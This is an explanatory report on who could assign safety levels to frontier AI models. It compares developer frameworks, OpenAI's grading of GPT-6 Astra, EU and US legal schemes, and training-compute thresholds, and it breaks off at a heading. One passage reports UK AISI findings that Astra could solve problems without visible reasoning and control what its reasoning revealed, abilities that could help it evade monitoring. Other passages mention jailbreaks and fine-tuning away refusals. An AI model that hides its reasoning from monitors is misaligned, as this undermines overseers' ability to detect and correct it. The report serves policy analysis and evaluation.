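# What an external body would need to assign safety levels to frontier AI models

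## Safety levels for AI models and who sets them today

A safety level is a grade that a developer gives an AI model based on the harm the model could enable or cause. The grade determines which safeguards the model must have. Developers grade frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws usually define these models by the amount of computation used in training. A single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and plan laboratory work, so nobody can list all its uses in advance. Developers therefore look for a few abilities that could contribute to mass harm.

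Each safety level starts from a capability threshold, a description of something a model can do that would raise the risk of severe harm. A common example is the ability to give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Once the developer concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer must put safeguards in place. These may include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running filters that catch misuse, and protecting the model's weights from theft. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model without the developer's filters.

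To find out whether a model has crossed a threshold, developers run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. A high score is fairly easy to interpret, but a low one may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers failed to bring it out. Bringing it out through better prompts, tools or further training is called elicitation, and it is easy to do badly. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, reports in the public history of its safety policy that some of its 2024 tests lacked basic techniques such as asking the model to reason step by step, though it thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

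The idea of safety levels comes from laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. US health agencies sort such work into four biosafety levels. At level 1, for organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, an open bench and good hygiene are enough. At level 4, for viruses such as Ebola, staff work in sealed suits or sealed cabinets inside an isolated unit. Anthropic borrowed the scheme in September 2023 for its "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). The analogy is loose. Virologists grade Ebola on decades of outbreaks and experiments, but a new AI model has no such history, and its abilities can grow after release as people give it new tools.

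### The developers' frameworks

Anthropic's scheme has moved far from the laboratory model. The first Responsible Scaling Policy tied each capability level to the measures needed to keep catastrophic risk acceptable, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those measures in place in time. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

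Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, has four thresholds:

- The model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons.
- The model can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon of this kind, with effects comparable to COVID-19 or worse.
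- People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe.
- The model can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to meet the industry standard alone. It argues that if a careful developer paused by itself, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

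Anthropic now uses the term ASL only for safeguards already in use. The "ASL-3 protections", which it applies at the first threshold, include filters on the model's inputs and outputs, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the filters, and security controls. For future models, Anthropic has replaced fixed lists of controls, which it calls "overly rigid", with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is contained. This makes the policy more adaptable but the grade harder to check, because an inspector has to judge whether an argument is convincing instead of ticking off a list. Anthropic concedes that two parties may differ widely on what good risk assessment looks like, and writes that third parties would probably be best placed to decide which arguments are adequate.

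For now, the company itself makes the decision. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with development or deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that helps choose the board. The assessment needs approval from the board and the Trust only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. Outside reviewers may publish criticism of the company's risk reports but cannot overturn its conclusions. Anthropic must commission an outside review if the Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the fourth threshold and the public version leaves out important information.

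OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still uses ascending levels, High and Critical, for each of three categories of capability. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at High could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one at Critical could open unprecedented routes. Severe harm here means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

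| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full engineering of a biological threat with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity across many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
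| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, against a 2024 baseline | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release and suitable security while OpenAI develops it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, recommends safeguards. Senior management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version of these rules was on the way. In September, OpenAI still applied its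 2025 definition of Critical in cybersecurity.

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people and the acceleration of AI research, and takes a more exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company runs "early warning" evaluations with an alert point set below each level to give it time to prepare. When a model reaches a level, Google DeepMind recommends how strongly to secure its weights and prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's own governance bodies judge that case before release.

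The three schemes differ in what they grade and in how firmly a grade binds the company. In each, the company that built the model also interprets the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of safety frameworks across the industry, found that developers keep discretion at key decision points and that most have no mechanism for independent oversight of their safety decisions.

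### How OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, which it released on 3 September 2026, shows how much judgement it takes to turn a test score into a grade. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. Its earlier models had reached only High. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began to monitor every use of the model as an agent (a system that acts through software tools).

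OpenAI was already on alert because agents running one of its hacking tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks while it repaired the weaknesses the incident exposed.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports that Astra achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. OpenAI distrusted the result because the flaws might have been in Astra's training data. In one task, the model failed to exploit its assigned flaw and instead used a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a new test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered two flaws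 that nobody had reported.

OpenAI's security experts then gave Astra two real targets, a browser and the core of an operating system, without any advice. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

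These results did not clearly meet the definition of Critical, which calls for success against "many" hardened systems, because OpenAI's experts had tried only two. In tests by Irregular, a private security laboratory that OpenAI brought in, Astra solved 86 of 226 realistic hacking challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. It succeeded against browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Another assessor could have read the same evidence as strong High. OpenAI chose Critical, the stricter grade, and announced it in *Path to Astra* (2026) on 1 September.

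The biology grade looks more mechanical, since OpenAI sets a provisional pass mark for each test, often the score of a strong human expert. Astra passed three of the four tests for High, but one of those passes depended on OpenAI counting refusals as correct answers. Astra scored 63% on questions about hands-on laboratory knowledge, below the pass mark of 80%, but it had declined to answer many of them. OpenAI counted those refusals as correct because the model may be able to answer questions it refuses, and this raised the score to 90%. OpenAI also thought that two of the tests might have become too easy to be useful. It graded Astra High in biology as a precaution, found no sign of Critical on four further tests, and placed the model below High in self-improvement.

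OpenAI based its safeguards on these grades. It encrypted stored copies of Astra and trained the model to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Filters check conversations for misuse, and a second system monitors the model's reasoning and actions for signs that it is exceeding its instructions. Constantin put the overhead of the new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. OpenAI initially limited the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later.

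One step in this sequence is hard to check against OpenAI's own rules. In 2025 the company had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and it had committed to halting further development until it did. In August 2026 it halted part of Astra's development and continued smaller-scale work under tighter controls. On 28 August, four days before it declared the model Critical, it restarted a large training run for a future version. Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on when Astra became Critical and on whether the new controls count as a Critical standard. OpenAI settled both points itself. Its Safety Advisory Group advised that the safeguards were sufficient for release, and its leadership made the final decision based on an internal report. The public has seen a summary of that report.

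### The outside bodies

Several organisations outside the developers now examine frontier models. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, tests models by agreement with their developers. The department renamed it from the US AI Safety Institute to CAISI in June 2025, and to CAISSI in autumn 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work, also under voluntary agreements. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act and has legal powers over their developers, but it does not place models on the developers' scales. Among private evaluators, METR, a US non-profit, measures how long and difficult a task AI agents can complete on their own, while Irregular specialises in hacking and SecureBio in biology.

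Outside bodies test models and advise developers, but developers make the decisions. Findings can be uncomfortable for a developer without changing its decision. Some of OpenAI's monitors read a model's written reasoning, and UK AISI measured two of Astra's abilities that could limit what such monitors detect. It found that Astra could solve mathematics problems with a "time horizon" of about 31 minutes without writing down any reasoning, compared with under 4 minutes for its predecessor, and that it could largely control what its written reasoning revealed. UK AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not directly test whether Astra succeeds in doing so, and made no claim about how well monitoring works overall. It had little time for testing and did not complete its tests of Astra as an agent. OpenAI published these findings in the system card and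 released the model.

To set safety levels in a developer's place, an external body would first need the legal authority to make them binding. It would also need access to the model and its safeguards before release, the capacity (skilled staff and computing power) to test them, and time to finish testing before customers receive the model. Developers would want their trade secrets kept confidential, and the public has an interest in keeping some findings secret, such as a working attack on a browser. Because a level can delay a valuable product, developers would also need a way to appeal levels they think are wrong.

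## What it means to assign a level

Assigning a safety level means making a binding decision that a model belongs to a particular grade on a scale. The scale has to exist before the decision, so that similar models receive the same grade for the same reasons, and the grade has to change what the developer must do. Governments and private assessors already do several things that resemble assignment but lack one of these features.

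| Activity | What comes out of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluating | A measurement of what a model can do or tends to do | Irregular counts how many hacking challenges GPT-6 Astra solves |
| Advising | A recommendation that somebody else may reject | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards to management |
| Auditing | A finding on whether a company followed a set of rules | An outside firm checks that a developer kept to its own safety framework |
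| Certifying | A statement that something meets a published standard | A test house confirms that a kettle meets an electrical safety standard |
| Licensing | Permission to do what the law otherwise forbids | A medicines regulator allows a company to sell a drug |
| Vetoing a release | An order that stops one launch or use | A government tells a company to withdraw a named model |
| Assigning | A binding grade on a common scale | An agency places a model at the second of four levels, and the developer must apply the safeguards for that level |

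One organisation may do several of these things, but they need different resources. Evaluation takes skilled testers and access to the model. Assignment takes legal authority, and an agency could in principle assign levels without a laboratory, using tests that others had run. A legislature could attach a licence or a veto to a level, for example by forbidding the release of any model at the highest level, and could later relax that ban without changing any model's level.

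### The parts of an assignment

Anyone designing a process for assigning safety levels has to settle six points: what receives the level (the object), which levels exist (the scale), how strong the evidence must be (the standard of proof), who decides, what the developer must then do (the consequence), and when the level lapses or comes up for review (the expiry).

It is hard to define what a safety level applies to. Assessors test a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, but customers use a product that adds filters, tools and instructions and may contain later weights. If the level covers only the checkpoint, the developer needs a new decision for every update. If it covers everything the developer later builds from that checkpoint, it soon extends to abilities that nobody tested.

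The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) favour the broad option. The Commission treats everything a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model, including later versions made before or after release. Pre-training is the long first stage of training that gives a model its general abilities. On this reading, the model from the training run that OpenAI restarted in August 2026 would share Astra's grade only if it was built on Astra's pre-training.

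The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would extend an emergency order against one model to any later model trained in substantial part on the first model's outputs, unless the order said otherwise. An external body could instead grade the company on its security and management. That would show how well the company handles risk in general, but not which of its models needs the strictest protection.

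A safety scale can be fixed, or it can move as models improve. OpenAI's High level in biology is fixed, because it compares the help a model gives novices with the tools available in 2021. The EU's scale moves, because its higher grade is for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the European Commission expects that bar to rise over time. A new model might therefore fall outside the grade even though an equally capable one fell inside it two years earlier. A moving scale keeps the number of regulated models manageable, but it works badly for some dangers, because a model that can help a novice make a weapon does not become safer when another model gets better at it.

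Expiry matters because a model's abilities can grow after the assessment. An expiry rule can name a date, an event such as the addition of a new tool, or both.

### Danger before and after safeguards

A dangerous model can be released fairly safely. The bare model's danger is the harm someone could do with its full abilities and no safeguards. Residual risk is the risk that remains once refusal training, filters and security are in place. OpenAI graded the bare model when it counted Astra's refusals in biology as correct answers.

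If a model's level determines its required safeguards, the level cannot also depend on them. Suppose an agency lowered a model's level because the developer had installed good filters. The lower level would no longer require those filters, so the developer could remove them, and the model would then belong at the higher level again. The European Commission avoids this problem by not accepting present or planned safeguards as a reason to keep a model out of its higher grade, though the developer can count them towards the duties that come with that grade.

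If a level is based on the bare model, someone must still judge whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for that level. This second judgement covers residual risk, which depends on how the model is released. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter every request and close the accounts of people who misuse the model, but it can do neither if it publishes the weights for download. The level should be the same in both cases because the bare model is identical, but the safeguards that are adequate for the hosted model are useless for the downloadable one.

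### Two assessors with the same test results

A scale might have two levels, with the higher one for models that can give a novice real help in making a known biological weapon. Two assessors receive the same file on a model. The model passed three written tests and failed a fourth on hands-on laboratory work, and the testers had only two weeks to draw out its abilities. Both assessors estimate a 40% chance that the model can give such help.

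Suppose two assessors agree that there is a 40% chance a model has a dangerous ability. The first assigns the higher safety level only if she is at least 90% sure that the model has the ability, so she assigns the lower one. The second assigns the lower level only if he is at least 90% sure that the model lacks the ability, so he assigns the higher one. They would assign the same level if the chance were 10% or less, or 90% or more. Anywhere in between, the level depends on whether the assessor requires proof of danger or proof of safety.

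The better rule depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the model has the ability, *M* the cost of giving a dangerous model the lower level, and *F* the cost of giving a harmless model the higher one. The expected cost of assigning the lower level is *pM*, and that of assigning the higher level is (1 − *p*)*F*. The higher level is therefore the better choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

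If a missed danger is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 10%, which is the second assessor's rule. The first assessor's cut-off of 90% makes sense only if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a missed danger, which is hard to defend when the danger is mass death and a false alarm delays a product. But nobody can estimate *p* or *M* with much confidence. And once models get top marks on the available tests, assessors who demand proof of safety can no longer rule anything out, so they put every new model at the highest level, whether or not it is dangerous.

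The two rules also give developers different incentives for testing. If the assessor must prove danger, doubt leads to the lower level, so a developer gains from short, weak tests. If somebody must prove safety, doubt leads to the higher level, and the developer needs thorough testing to get a lower one. OpenAI applied a version of the second rule to itself when it tightened its controls because it could no longer rule out that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity.

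### The EU AI Act

Of the three legal schemes examined here, the EU's comes closest to assigning levels. It has two grades: general-purpose models, and general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which means a risk of large-scale harm, for example to public health or security, that is specific to the most capable models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which gives the text in force, lists two ways a model can enter the higher grade. The first is to have "high impact capabilities", which any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is legally presumed to have. The second is for the Commission to decide, using criteria in an annex to the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent.

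The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure, and the guidelines fill in the details:

1. The developer notifies the Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. Companies plan their computing before they train, so this duty can arise before training ends.
2. With the notification, the developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises developers to describe the model's design and training as well.
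3. The Commission accepts or rejects the argument and gives reasons. Before a rejection, the developer sees a draft and may reply. Its duties continue in the meantime.
4. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end. The developer must notify it again if the relevant facts change substantially.
5. Separately, the Commission may designate a model as one with systemic risk. It can do so on its own initiative, after an alert from its scientific panel, or because a developer failed to notify it.
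6. A developer whose model the Commission has designated under the annex criteria may ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new and detailed reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

Usually, a developer takes on the extra duties without an official decision, as soon as it calculates that its total computing exceeds the threshold. The Commission makes an individual decision only when a developer disputes the grade or when the Commission itself designates a model. Those decisions fully count as assigning a level, because they place a named model on a common scale with binding consequences.

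The standard of proof differs between the two routes. For a model above the threshold, the burden is on the developer, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, in the European Commission's words. This is close to the second assessor's rule. For a model below the threshold, the Commission must itself conclude that the capabilities or impact are equivalent.

Classifying a model places broad duties on its developer. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. A model just past the threshold gets the same grade as the most capable model on the market, so nobody can tell from the grade alone which of them needs a top-security data centre. The developer first decides how much security its model needs, and the Commission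 can challenge that decision.

It is unclear whether the Commission has yet designated any model on its own initiative, though Article 52 requires it to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. The grade already affects what developers are asked. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for those with systemic-risk models. For 2026, the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold and put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). For now, a model's grade therefore depends mostly on a count of computing operations.

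The European Commission's power to block a model is separate from its power to grade one. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it may keep a general-purpose model off the market as an urgent interim measure only if it has initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act and there is a risk of serious damage, for example to health. A high grade alone is not enough, and the regulation does not limit the measure to models with systemic risk.

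### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, makes that determination after consulting other officials.

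This scale has two grades and covers only hacking, so a model that could help to start a pandemic but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside it. The tests concern the model's abilities, so a designation is a judgement about the bare model, which may still be in development. Section 3 sets no expiry date for a designation and no procedure for disputing one.

The designation differs from an assignment because the NSA can put a model in a category, but the category does not bind the developer to any safeguard. The framework is voluntary, and a developer that stays out has no duties under section 3. One that joins can ask the government whether its model is covered, give agencies early access to it for up to 30 days, and help choose the "trusted partners" who receive it before everyone else. The president also ruled out reading the section as authority for any mandatory licensing, preclearance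 or permitting of new models.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the agencies draw the criteria too narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It also mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. The US government imposed that restriction without grading the model. It has also graded models, but without binding their developers.

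### The verifier in the FRONTIER Act

Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the government. This would apply to companies that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. At least every six months, the IVO would report on the company's safety framework, management, monitoring of risks and efforts to reduce them.

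The IVO would judge whether all this achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Despite the word "levels", the House of Representatives bill contains no series of grades. Mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of how likely and how large each is. The developer would still choose its own risk thresholds and decide whether a model had crossed them. The IVO could find those thresholds inadequate, but it would have no common scale for grading models.

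The IVO weighs a model's residual risk against its benefits, so it could reach different verdicts on two models that would get the same safety level. Suppose two models carry the same residual risk of helping a terrorist, but one also speeds up cancer research. The IVO could accept the safeguards on that model and reject those on the other. Some weighing of benefits is reasonable when deciding whether to allow a release. But it is a poor guide to how securely a company should store a model's weights, because a thief gains just as much from stealing the useful model as the other one.

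An IVO could recommend corrections, and the company would have 14 days to describe its response. The IVO would then have a week to say whether it considered that response adequate. The bill sets penalties for refusing access or failing to report, but none specifically for rejecting a recommendation. The Commerce Department could, however, write rules on when corrections become mandatory. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

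The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model by emergency order. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless renewed. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. The EU instead puts the burden of proof on the developer of any model above the compute threshold.

The bill also has a separate annual audit, which applies to somewhat smaller developers too. An outside auditor would report whether the company had substantially complied with its own published framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass every year. The IVO's review is meant to catch this problem, because it covers whether the framework itself is adequate.

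### Setting the standard and applying it

Each of these schemes needs somebody to write the standard and somebody to decide whether a particular model meets it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that Executive Order 14409 gives both jobs to the director of the NSA. Liu argues that without a qualified outsider involved, nobody can catch the agency's mistakes, which makes its designations less credible. The order clearly gives the director the decision on the threshold, but it is less specific about who applies it, leaving developers to ask "the Federal Government" whether a given model has crossed it. No independent assessor has a part in either decision.

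Liu proposes that the Defense Department use federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. Their contracts limit outside work, so they do not depend on funding from the developers whose models they would examine. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they authorise cloud services for government use.

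Involving another organisation would add a handover, and developers are impatient to release. Liu concedes that the change would take time and resources but considers this manageable, because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. Liu does not estimate the delay. A delay could matter a good deal in a review of at most 30 days, especially if the centre and the agency disagreed about a result.

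A body that both writes and applies the standard can also replace a suspect test at once, as OpenAI did after Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. If the roles were split, the assessor might have to wait for the standard-setter to replace the test, unless the rules let the assessor do it.

The research centres would be independent of developers but less so of the government. The Defense Department would appoint them and is also the NSA's parent department, and Liu counts their existing work with the agencies as an advantage. They would be well placed to notice that the NSA had run a test badly, but they might be less willing to argue that it had set the threshold in the wrong place. Few people outside government could make that argument either while the threshold is classified.

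The European Commission combines the roles too, since it can amend the compute threshold and rules on developers' objections to it. But the threshold is public, and the Commission must give reasons when it rejects an objection. A developer or independent researcher can therefore dispute both the threshold and how the Commission applied it, without the procedure needing another assessor.

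## Training compute as a substitute for measuring capability

The EU's compute threshold lets the European Commission classify a model before anyone has tested it. Capability tests come late in development, and experts can interpret the same results differently. Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a single figure that a developer can estimate before training starts.

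Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out the case for sorting models by this figure. It rests on three main premises:

- The developer knows the figure before training ends, so a regulator can act before release.
- Outsiders can check the figure from records, without seeing the model's design or data.
- Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm.

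Heim and Koessler add that training costs rise with compute. They estimate that a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million in computing, ten times as much as a 10^25 run, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. But they want compute used only as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, is more pessimistic, arguing that the link between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so quickly, that fixed thresholds will probably fail. Hooker also objects that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number.

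| Rule | Threshold in operations | Effect of crossing it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23, for models that generate language, images or video | Duties on documentation and copyright | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10^25 | Legal presumption that the model belongs in the higher grade | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Duty to report to the government | Revoked |
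| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Public reports on each new model, with further duties for bigger companies | Bill |

Proposals for international agreements differ even more. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight, four of which name thresholds. The level above which they would ban training altogether ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Working out the figure

For a standard language model, the usual estimate of training compute is

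*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and *D* is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training data. The 6 comes from the two steps of training. To predict the next token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. To work out how each parameter should change, it does about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token.

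A model with 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations.

This is 3.6 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about a third of the US figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is close to this example. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach the US figure of 10^26.

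The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to compute. The European Commission (2025) lists a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 operations to train, and one with 600 million that took more, 1.3 × 10^23, because its developer used eleven times as much text. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, *N* in the formula should count only the active ones.

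A developer chooses *N* and *D* before the main training run and reserves the chips to match, so the first premise holds well for that run. The Commission expects an estimate before the run starts, and a developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking the total. The estimate may be off by up to 30%. That matters little for a model at 3.6 × 10^25, but a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10^24 could be just over the EU's threshold.

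### What belongs in the count

After the main run, developers fine-tune the model on smaller sets of examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In 2024, Heim and Koessler advised regulators not to count the compute used in these later stages. It usually added only about 1% to the compute of the main run, and developers would have had to recount after every update.

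That advice is now outdated. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that around September 2024, developers found ways to use much more reinforcement learning effectively. It cites an estimate that compute for this later training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, a stage that starts at 1% of the main run's compute would match it in eight months. Epoch AI did not expect such growth to last much more than a year, but a count that leaves out reinforcement learning could now miss a large share of total training compute.

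The FRONTIER Act and the EU's rules both count the compute used for reinforcement learning. This makes the total harder to predict, because a developer may continue reinforcement learning for as long as the model keeps improving. The total is also harder to calculate, because the model may write thousands of attempts of varying length, and only some of them may change its weights. The formula 6*ND* no longer gives the answer, so an inspector needs logs of everything the model generated.

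Another problem is that the Commission's count leaves out some of the computation behind synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. The count includes the operations used to write private synthetic data, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes the training of the model that wrote the data, even in distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.

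Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, using 2.4 × 10^26 operations. The developer then uses it to generate a trillion tokens, which takes about 4 × 10^24 operations because generation needs only two per parameter per token. Training a second model, with 50 billion parameters, on 10 trillion tokens that include the generated ones takes another 3 × 10^24. The smaller model's official total is 7 × 10^24, below the EU's threshold, although it learned from the output of a model far above that threshold. If the developer published the synthetic data, the total would fall to 3 × 10^24, because the Commission doesn't count the compute used to generate publicly available data.

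Counting the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total would close this gap, but every small model that had learned from a leading one would then cross the threshold, including many that are harmless. No way of counting fixes this, because the number of operations does not measure how much of the larger model's ability the smaller one picked up.

Under the EU's guidelines, a company that modifies another developer's finished model usually takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. If the company cannot find out the original figure for a systemic-risk model, it uses a third of 10^25 floating-point operations instead. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the main training run, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).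 Someone could therefore fine-tune a model to stop refusing dangerous requests while staying far below the limit.

### Checking a developer's figure

An inspector with access to the developer's records can calculate the total in a second way, from the hardware:

compute = number of chips × running time × peak speed per chip × share of that speed achieved.

An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the Commission's example. If 16,000 of them run for 53 days at half that speed, they perform about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the same total as for the model in the earlier example. If a developer's 6*ND* figure were half that, the inspector would have good reason to ask what else the chips were used for. The share of peak speed is the least reliable input because it comes from the developer's own logs. The inspector also has to know which number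 format the developer used, because chips run faster with less precise numbers.

Cloud companies that rent out chips keep their own records of how many chips each customer used and for how long. Heim and Koessler point out that these companies can confirm this usage without seeing the customer's model or data. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses extending this record-keeping and verification to the running of finished models, where cloud companies would face huge numbers of small requests instead of a few long jobs.

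Neither chip counts nor cloud bills show what a computation was for. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments, not to final training runs or serving customers. A developer's total capacity therefore sets only an upper limit on any one run, and that limit is now too high to be of much use. Lee (2025) calculated that the biggest site could complete more than 20 runs the size of GPT-4's in a month (*Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*). Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10^25 operations, so the site could do 10^25 operations in about 17 hours, and a run of that size could easily pass for an experiment.

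Some developers own their data centres, so an inspector cannot ask an outside provider how much compute they used. Others could spread a training run over several sites and suppliers, and an inspector would have to add up records from all of them. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* treats this as a serious threat to thresholds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that training across several data centres may become feasible, but considers it unlikely that anyone will ever train a leading model on a large number of home computers. If so, an inspector can concentrate on data centres.

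Without the developer's records, outsiders have to guess how much compute a model was trained with. When a developer publishes neither the model's size nor its hardware, Epoch AI infers the compute from the model's test scores. It tried this method on models with known totals and was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It put GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP with low confidence, and if that estimate is too low by the same factor, the true total is above 10^26. It also listed 22 models that it thought were below 10^25, though it could not rule out that they were above it. An agency could not use such estimates to settle a dispute. Using them to assign safety levels would also be circular, because compute is supposed to substitute for measuring capability, and these estimates are themselves based on capability tests.

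The second premise therefore holds if the inspector can see the developer's training logs and compare them with chip or billing records. Together, these records make it hard for the developer to misreport its training compute by a large amount, though they may not reveal a run the developer never declared.

### How well compute tracks capability

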